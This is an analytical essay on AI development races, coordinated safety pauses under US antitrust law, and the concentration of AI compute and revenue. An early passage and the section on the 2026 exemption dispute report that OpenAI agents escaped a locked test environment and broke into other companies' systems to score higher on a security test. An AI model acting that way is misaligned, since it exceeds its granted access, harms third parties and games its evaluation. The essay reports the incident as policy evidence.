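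A single project, or a few developers bound by a pact, could also go more slowly. If three American developers are within two months of one another and their nearest foreign rival is eight months behind, the leader can wait only two months before it risks losing first place, while the three together can wait eight. The real margin looks smaller. In December 2026 the best Chinese open model was about three months behind the best public American one, so an American pact would allow little extra time unless China joined it or fell further behind.

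The argument became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said society might need AI development to be paced. The incident is good evidence that capable agents can escape control, but weaker evidence that competition is to blame, because a project with no rivals could make the same mistake, and OpenAI paused while its rivals carried on.

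### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the racing argument. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

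A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

The easiest case to solve is the one in which nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost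 balance when

s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team chooses complete safety.

The paper also solves the model for teams that know only their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone knows everything, the ablest team always wins, and its safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. A team far ahead can afford to be careful, while one with a rival just behind it cannot. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

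| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Ignorance makes it less likely, which surprised the authors. Extra teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. With this relative importance of ability (μ) at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team seldom beats four others.

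Armstrong and colleagues' model supports reducing enmity between developers as much as reducing their number, although people usually cite it in favour of fewer developers. When nobody knows any team's ability, safety in the model depends only on the level of enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 are exactly as safe as two with an enmity of 1. Armstrong and colleagues suggest shared discoveries, common aims and agreements to take more care than teams would in equilibrium, as well as mergers.

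The result also depends on strong assumptions, including that the winner takes everything. In today's market, a company can earn billions from the second-best model, so it loses less by waiting. The assumption will fit better if AI research becomes largely automated and the first developer pulls far ahead.

Another assumption in the model is that every gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks safety can help a company compete. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them, and says those companies then became much more interested in those practices. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, and he accepts that companies face commercial pressure to cut corners. But if safety attracts even some staff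 and customers, precautions are less of a competitive disadvantage than they are in the model.

The model also leaves out smaller accidents that could serve as warnings. Its teams choose their precautions once, and the first accident is final. OpenAI did have a smaller accident and could change its methods afterwards.

In the model, a team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on safety, so it would choose complete safety and the chance of disaster would be zero. This doesn't show that a single developer is best overall, because the model leaves out the main reason to fear one, which is what it might do after it wins. For the concentration of power, this is the model's most important omission. An outcome counts as a success whether the winner shares control or rules everyone else permanently.

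### Should the West have one project?

Some people have proposed merging the leading Western developers into a single project, usually under the US government and often modeled on the Manhattan Project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) weighs that idea. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

A merger would end the race between Western companies, but Forethought is less sure that it would ease the race with China. A national project with all of America's chips might look more threatening to Beijing than several companies selling chatbots, and China might respond with a crash programme of its own. The effect on security is also uncertain. A state project could be much better protected and have fewer places to attack, but it would be the most valuable target in the world.

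Forethought is most worried that centralising AI development would concentrate power. Several developers can expose one another's misconduct, and a customer, employee or government agency that distrusts one can go to another. A single project would remove those alternatives and put whoever runs it in a very strong position. On balance, Forethought leans against centralising, though it thinks preparing good safeguards for either outcome is more useful than campaigning for one.

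That judgement seems right on the evidence so far. The argument that a small group could take lasting control assumes that the group has exclusive access to the most capable systems. This is the argument's weakest premise, but a single project would deliberately make it true. Supporters of a single project would need to show that internal checks, such as a divided chain of command and access for the opposition in the legislature, could replace the checks that rival developers now provide unintentionally.

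### Banning superintelligence for now

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it.

A ban on superintelligent systems appeals both to people worried about racing and to people worried about concentrated power. In the racing model, it removes the prize, so the number of teams and their enmity matter much less. It would also stop any company or government from being the only one with such a system. The alternatives usually trade one danger for the other. A single project reduces racing by concentrating power, while open competition spreads power but may speed up the race.

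Enforcement is the main difficulty. Inspectors would have to watch large data centres in every country able to build them, and somebody would have to decide which training runs came too close to breaching the ban. Inspectors would have few chip suppliers to watch because the industry is concentrated, so a policy that spread chip-making more widely would make the ban harder to enforce. Better training methods would also let developers do more with the same chips, so a fixed limit on computing would gradually stop working.

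A ban would also leave much of today's concentration in place. Nvidia would still dominate chips, and whoever had the best permitted model would keep that advantage, perhaps for longer. A leader could still use systems weaker than superintelligence for surveillance or to replace disloyal officials.

Amodei argues that stopping AI development entirely is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and everyone would lose its benefits. A ban would badly damage the company he runs, but his concern about authoritarian states still has force, because a ban that only democracies obeyed would let others build powerful AI first. Supporters of a ban therefore want it to be international, which is better in principle but harder to achieve.

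### How American law judges agreements between rivals

Amodei wants developers to slow down together instead. That could be illegal in the United States, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade".

Some agreements are illegal automatically, or *per se*, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a court puts an agreement in this category, it won't consider justifications for it, because such agreements are so often harmful that judges see no point in examining each one.

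Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which compares an agreement's harm to competition with its benefits. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then offer a justification, and the plaintiff can respond that an agreement that restricted competition less could have achieved the same thing.

A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, since rivals would be promising one another not to develop or release products. Courts sometimes weigh such an agreement's effects on competition, under the "rule of reason", instead of treating it as automatically illegal. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court did this for limits on televised college football because sports teams must agree on some rules to play at all, though the NCAA still lost. AI developers would find it harder to argue for the same treatment,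 because they can sell models without an agreement.

Safety may not count as a justification even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". No court has ruled on whether frontier AI is different, but Felstead thinks one might be more lenient because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

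The risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had found adequate safeguards. The paper describes four versions of this scheme, and Felstead assessed how each would fare under section 1.

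| Version | What each developer does | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | Promises its rivals to stop when a member's model fails | High, possibly automatic illegality |
| Mutual auditor | Signs its own contract with an auditor who tells everyone when to stop | In between, since one firm's failure still halts another's work |
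| Legal requirement | Obeys a statute or regulation | None for obeying it |

A developer may lawfully copy a rival's pause, because courts don't treat imitation alone as an agreement. This is the private option with the least legal risk, but it is also the least reliable, because the developer can't count on the rival to keep pausing. Commitments, notices, inspections and penalties would make the pause more reliable, but Felstead points out that they would also help prove an illegal agreement.

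OpenAI's Charter, an early statement of its principles, promises that if a careful rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Felstead argues that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but helping would require the rival's consent, and the two companies might then have an agreement to restrict output.

Many forms of cooperation carry less legal risk. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, runs a scheme for sharing safety information. Neither needed an exemption, which suggests that the legal problem is mostly with joint limits on development. But the joint tests covered only released models, and fear of a lawsuit might discourage developers from sharing more sensitive work with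 each other.

### The 2026 dispute over an exemption

Amodei made his proposal on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because OpenAI's escaped agents had behaved like a fanatical collective. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful.

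Amodei's plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian countries, as far as they could verify it. The second step raised the antitrust problem, so Amodei wanted the US government to mediate or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

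Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but did not think the companies needed to wait for an exemption or a new law to start. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On social media, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that his administration saw the leading companies' request for an exemption as an attempt to protect themselves from competition. It describes the exemption they sought from Congress and regulators as broad, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one. Later in September, the White House and leading companies reached a voluntary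 accord, which Amodei says encourages outside evaluation across the industry.

The "moat-digging" charge is plausible for some pacts but not others. If only the leaders slow down, smaller developers can catch up. But the pact could preserve the leaders' lead if they also write rules that bind smaller developers or share knowledge only among themselves.

Critics on the left had a similar objection to the companies' role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when the company that was winning proposed it. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other groups asked for binding safety standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute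 and Consumer Reports, so these requests had support from people worried about catastrophe as well as people worried about corporate power.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. They proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington has leaders willing to take charge of the problem. Without an exemption, talks fit the law best when companies exchange test results and incident reports and then decide separately what to do, and worst when they agree on a common release date.

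Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had introduced a narrower bill in Congress on 23 July, before Amodei's essay. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) says the bill is meant to settle how antitrust law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage, including distillation. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, also cites other national security risks from frontier models, and says companies could coordinate their responses as well as share information.

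Much of what the bill allows could depend on how the word "responses" is interpreted. Companies that jointly block an attacker's accounts are responding to a threat, and companies that jointly delay a model because it could help attackers might say they are too, although neither sponsor presented the bill as a way to slow AI down. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), and it does not appear to have moved since. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

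On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (*Buist v. Anthropic*). They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They want to represent subscribers nationwide, and they seek an injunction and triple damages.

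*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, with no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It cites Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that he knew about the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

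The companies can reply that agreeing in public that AI should slow down is different from promising to delay a particular model. The public statements set no dates, limits or penalties. Lehane's confirmation that the companies were already working together is more awkward for them, because the court might let the plaintiffs find out what that work involved. The court does not appear to have ruled in the case by early December 2026.

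Many antitrust specialists would prefer clearer guidance to a new exemption. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. They asked for public comments on new guidance in February 2026 but had not yet published a draft, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. CEI, a free-market research group, responded by asking for guidance on AI safety and security.

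In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, partly because of the *Professional Engineers* case.

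Guidance would help less than its supporters suggest, because it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. A supportive letter from the Justice Department might have influenced the judge in *Buist*, but it couldn't have stopped four subscribers from suing. Only Congress could prevent such suits, either by exempting certain agreements from antitrust law or by passing a law that requires the slowdown.

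Amodei has since put more weight on legislation. His November essay outlines a law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself without people, and a slower pace at the frontier. In the meantime, Amodei says Anthropic is taking some of these steps on its own. Acting alone carries little antitrust risk, but it doesn't oblige other developers to do the same.

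### A test case: four firms delay dangerous models

Suppose four developers have 90 per cent of the market for frontier models. They agree to test how much each new model helps a beginner make a biological weapon, and not to release any model that scores above 50 until its safeguards have passed a second test. One firm's new model scores 62. That firm holds it back for three months, and the others hold back similar models.

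The details would decide how a court saw this agreement:

| Feature | More like safety cooperation | More like a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Outside scientists set it for one specific danger | The firms set it by general ability, so it catches every better model |
| Who tests | An independent laboratory | The firms themselves |
| What stops | Release of models that fail | All new models, or research as well |
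| Information shared | Test results and accidents | Prices, customers and launch plans |
| When it ends | As soon as the safeguards pass | When the four firms agree |
| Who can join | Any developer, on the same terms | Only the four leaders |
| Oversight | A government agency receives the records | Nobody outside the firms |

An agreement with everything in the last column would probably be automatically illegal. If it had everything in the middle column instead, the firms would have a respectable argument for the rule of reason, though they would still have promised to withhold products. Their argument is weaker if the other three firms must stop before anyone has tested their models, since a firm with a safe product would then be withholding it from customers only because a rival had failed a test.

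Suppose the firms have 30 million subscribers, and the delayed improvements would have been worth $2 a month to each. A three-month delay would cost subscribers $180 million, and triple damages would be $540 million. If the delay also lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, its expected benefit to the world is $1 billion. A regulator could reasonably approve the delay on those figures. A court that followed *Professional Engineers* might refuse to count the $1 billion, since avoiding a disaster doesn't make the market for AI more competitive.

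Even if the court did count it, the subscribers could argue that a milder arrangement would work as well, in which the firms publish their test results and each decides whether to wait. The firms would answer that the first to wait would lose customers to the other three, so none would wait. They would need evidence for this, such as an earlier case in which one of them released a risky model because a rival was about to release its own.

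An agreement to delay release could worsen one kind of concentration by widening the gap between the models the four firms have and those anyone else can use, since the firms could keep using the dangerous models internally. Applying the threshold to internal use would close that gap, but it would also make the agreement broader and harder to defend in court. A statute could cover both release and internal use without an agreement between the firms.

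## Is AI development becoming more concentrated?

An agreement among four leading developers matters much less if a fifth company can catch up with them within a year. People who want governments to restrain AI companies doubt that one can, while others think competition already restrains these companies. There is evidence for both views. Several companies are competing to build the best model, and the market leader changed recently. But five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and their share has grown. Two developers also receive more than half of what customers spend on generative AI.

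### The case that competition already works

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in a year and a half, which suggests that high barriers were not protecting OpenAI's lead. At the start of 2025, OpenAI had revenue of about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic had $1 billion. By August 2026, OpenAI had passed $40 billion and Anthropic had reached a reported $65 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026). Accounting explains part of Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. But accounting cannot explain most of the change, since Anthropic started with less than a fifth of OpenAI's revenue.

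Several economists and lawyers draw optimistic conclusions from this kind of rivalry. The economists Jamison and Hazlett reject the assumption that large or integrated technology companies hold back innovation. Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer, competition scholars at the International Center for Law & Economics, cite ChatGPT as evidence that data protects established companies less than people once thought, because OpenAI launched it without the user data that Google and Meta held.

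Korinek and Vipra (2024) provide some of the best evidence for the optimists in *Concentrating Intelligence*, although they worry about the future and expect strong pressure towards concentration. They found fierce competition at the time. Prices were close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which firms with similar products undercut one another until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. They also found that one new developer had reached the top group within 17 months.

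Switching between models also looks fairly easy. At least half of the developers in Mozilla's survey used both open and closed models, and a business that already uses two models can move work from one to the other when prices change.

Newcomers also benefit from improvements in public training methods and data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, a newcomer in 2025 could match a 2019 result with about one forty-fourth of the compute. But the largest run in this test was about a ten-millionth the size of a frontier run, so the gains at the frontier could be quite different.

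This is good evidence against the claim that one company already controls AI models. It is weaker evidence about the industries that supply AI developers, because developers that compete hard for customers may all rent computing from the same few suppliers.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter.

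To make these estimates, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts with chipmakers' revenue, then uses company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports to divide the chips among their owners. It compares different chips by dividing each one's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a million of Google's newest chips in the data count as 2.3 million H100s. Peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work, and the figures leave out some owners, but such errors probably would not reverse an eight-point rise.

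Nvidia has a smaller share of AI chips than its reputation suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google's own chips account for almost 4 million H100-equivalents, about a fifth of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide. That leaves Nvidia with less than 80 per cent, even before counting chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei. But most of these designers depend on TSMC to make their chips, so a problem there could disrupt several of them at once.

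Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated by country than by company. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, less than any of the four largest American owners, and their share had fallen. If each country counted as one owner, the five American companies' 71 per cent would alone put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) above 5,000. The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate puts smuggling at more than 100,000 advanced chips in 2024, which is significant for China but small compared with the world total of millions.

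The companies that use the compute are a different group from those that own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers used for research, training and running models in December 2025. The last column compares these estimates with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably operating at the time.

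| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

No developer used much more than a tenth of the world's AI compute, and the five together used about 38 per cent. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, advertising systems and other kinds of AI. These figures assume that companies took three months to install new chips. If they took six, only about 12 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five developers' combined share was about half.

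OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power ("compute") is growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an illustration in which the two companies start out using 20 per cent of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share would grow by a third each year, reaching 27 per cent after one year, 36 per cent after two and 47 per cent after three, at the end of 2028.

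Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to get there sooner. 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司* reports his forecast that they will control most available AI compute by 2028. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Because each new generation of chips does three to five times as much work per watt, that half would provide more compute than everything installed earlier.

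The forecast is plausible but depends on OpenAI and Anthropic continuing to outbid everyone else. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If chipmakers cannot speed up production further, the two companies can keep quadrupling their capacity only by taking it from other users. Epoch AI thinks their demand probably helped raise the rental price of AI chips by about 30 per cent in 2026.

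### Cloud computing has a changing leader group but a steady total

Published market shares are detailed enough to calculate an HHI for cloud computing. The figures below are Synergy Research Group's estimated shares of worldwide business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of each year, as reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

| Company | 2025 share | Squared | 2026 share | Squared |
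|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29 | 841 | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 20 | 400 | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 13 | 169 | 16 | 256 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Oracle | 3 | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| Total for the five | 69 | 1,435 | 69 | 1,325 |

The five companies' contribution to the index fell by 110 points because Amazon lost customers' spending, mainly to Google, which made the largest companies more equal. The five companies' combined share did not change, so other companies gained no share overall. In 2026, another 16 companies with published shares add only 33 points, and companies smaller than those add at most about 10. The full index is therefore about 1,360, well below the American threshold of 1,800.

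That worldwide figure may understate concentration. In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of the market in 2025, so the two alone would contribute between 1,800 and 3,200 points. Synergy also counts every kind of cloud infrastructure, and the market for large clusters of AI chips may be narrower.

SpaceX, with 3 per cent of the market, and Anthropic, with 2 per cent, entered the top ten in 2026. The market grew by 55 per cent in a year, to $168 billion a quarter. But Anthropic rents most of its computing from other companies on the list, so its arrival gives customers another seller but not an independent source of computing. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

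### Revenue is more concentrated than use

Anthropic and OpenAI take 89 per cent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information reported in The Decoder. Even if the two split that revenue equally, they would contribute about 3,960 points to an HHI. But the analysis leaves out Google, Microsoft and other large companies that sell AI. You and Bye cite estimates of $175 billion to almost $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, which is growing fast. Anthropic and OpenAI would have between 52 and 60 per cent of that market.

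A developer's share of use can be much larger than its share of revenue. Chinese developers' open models are among the most used on OpenRouter, but China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Customers may therefore have many models to choose from while only two developers earn enough from AI to pay for the most expensive research.

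### Rivals that depend on one another

Spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. It already takes up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Anthropic's figure is about eight times its annualised revenue in August. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, nevertheless thinks a shortage of finance is unlikely to be what immediately limits frontier developers' growth. The argument is convincing for Anthropic, but it does little to show that a newcomer without customers could raise enough money.

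Many of the companies competing in AI also do business with one another. Google competes with Anthropic but also rents computing to it and shares revenue with it. Amazon also receives part of Anthropic's revenue, and OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue until 2030. Nvidia both invests in Anthropic and OpenAI and supplies them. These ties give a cloud company less reason to undercut the developers it supplies or try to overtake them.

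SpaceX's AI business shows that a new company can build computing capacity quickly but still find it hard to challenge the leading developers. Founded as xAI in 2023, it built some of the world's largest data centres within about two years. In 2026 it agreed to rent one of them, Colossus 1, and part of another to Anthropic, one of the developers it had built them to challenge, for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX still trains its own models and is expanding elsewhere, so it remains a competitor.

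Some AI developers also share investors. tmychow's *The Intelligence Consolidation* lists the venture capital firm Sequoia as an investor in OpenAI, xAI and several other developers, and Andreessen Horowitz, another such firm, as an investor in many of the same companies. Small stakes usually give investors little control. Investors may spread their money this way because they don't know which developer will win, which would fit the optimists' account of an open race. Developers' ties with computing suppliers matter more because a developer cannot operate without computing.

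### Why fierce competition could still produce few survivors

Building a frontier model costs billions of dollars (a fixed cost), but serving one more customer costs little by comparison (a marginal cost). Korinek and Vipra argue that this gives large developers an advantage, because they can spread the fixed cost over more sales. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion on a model and another $1 to process each unit of a million tokens. A company that sells 20 billion units a year has an average cost of $1.50 per unit, while one that sells 2 billion has an average cost of $6.

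If competition pushes the price down to $1, both lose their whole $10 billion. Low prices may therefore be a sign that some companies will soon leave the market. When The Decoder reported on Anthropic and OpenAI, they were together losing more than $30 billion a year, mostly because of training costs. Investors can cover such losses for a while, but they will eventually want the companies to charge more or spend less.

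A simple calculation gives the number of developers a market can support. Let *R* be the market's annual revenue, *m* the share left after marginal costs, and *F* the fixed cost each developer must pay every year. If *n* equal developers divide the market, each has *mR*/*n* to cover *F*, so the largest number that can survive is

n = mR/F

A market with revenue of $200 billion, a margin of 40 per cent and a fixed cost of $16 billion per developer can support five developers. If revenue triples while fixed costs quadruple, it can support only three. If revenue grows fivefold and fixed costs still quadruple, it can support six.

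OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than their spending on compute, which is encouraging. Their combined revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion a year in about eight months of 2026. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Some of that spending serves customers instead of paying for research. Developers will be in greater danger if sales slow after they have committed to years of spending.

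Korinek and Vipra also worry about tipping, in which a company's small lead helps it gain a larger one until it has most of the customers. This could happen if a popular model's users gave its developer more corrections and examples of real work, which the developer then used to improve the next version and attract more users. OpenAI had about a billion users and still recently lost first place in revenue to Anthropic, which is evidence against a strong effect of this kind. The effect could be stronger for AI agents, though, because a developer may learn more from a record of a completed office task than from an ordinary conversation.

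Companies that operate in several layers have another advantage. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin and can be sure of some supply. Customers pay less only if the company passes on the saving, and developers that must rent chips from their competitors are at a disadvantage.

### Better algorithms do not remove the need for compute

The size of training runs does not seem to decide which company leads, since Anthropic has kept pace with smaller ones. Kaplan, its chief science officer, says algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in ability, though he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer, according to a statement by another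 Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, more than nine times that threshold.

This may favour newcomers with good ideas but little compute less than it first seems to, because a developer may need a great deal of compute to discover a method that later makes each training run cheap. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Much of that compute serves customers, and researchers need the rest to test ideas, most of which fail.

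Concentration depends more on what happens after a discovery than on the discovery itself. If the method becomes public, rivals can copy it without paying for the failed experiments, but if it stays secret, the company with the most experiments gets most of the benefit. Patel and Han's results show that public knowledge has improved a lot, but they cannot measure what developers have kept secret. Secrets spread through published papers, distillation and staff who change jobs.

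### What automated research does to a lead

AI that helps build its successor could make a small lead much more important. Anthropic already seems to be developing AI about twice as quickly as it did a year ago, according to AP's (2026) report on an assessment by the evaluator METR. The published evidence for this is thin. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

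Whether faster research helps the leader depends on when its rivals speed up too. Suppose a leader starts three months ahead of a follower, and both companies normally make one month of progress per month. The table shows their positions a year later, and how long the follower would then need to reach the leader's position at that time.

| What happens | Leader's position | Follower's position | Time to catch up |
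|---|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 15 | 12 | 3 months |
| Both double their speed at once | 27 | 24 | 1.5 months |
| The follower doubles its speed six months late | 27 | 18 | 4.5 months |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 27 | 12 | 15 months |

If two companies have equally useful AI, faster research shortens the leader's lead in time. The lead grows when one company has much better research tools than the other, or can afford to run many more of them. Diminishing returns would weaken this effect, because doubling the number of experiments may not double progress once the easy ideas have been tried.

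On the available evidence, several leading companies seem to be speeding up together rather than one pulling away. Epoch AI finds that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month, so Anthropic is not alone in automating its work. But both companies also have unreleased models. Anthropic has disclosed three, from August, September and November 2026, and rates the November model well above Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. Smaller developers can rent the public models to speed up their research, but they cannot use the unreleased ones. The most likely danger over the next few years is therefore a widening gap between two or three leaders and everyone else.

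### What would settle the disagreement

Optimists and pessimists often count different things in the same market, and both counts are accurate. Optimists look at customers' choice of models, and count five well-funded developers, a recent change of leader and dozens of cheap open models. Pessimists are concerned with whether developers can refuse a supplier's terms, so they count the handful of companies that supply nearly all of those developers with chips and computing.

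Optimists and pessimists also disagree about which models to compare. Optimists can point to the short gap between the best open and closed public models, which is good for customers, while pessimists care more about who has the best unreleased models.

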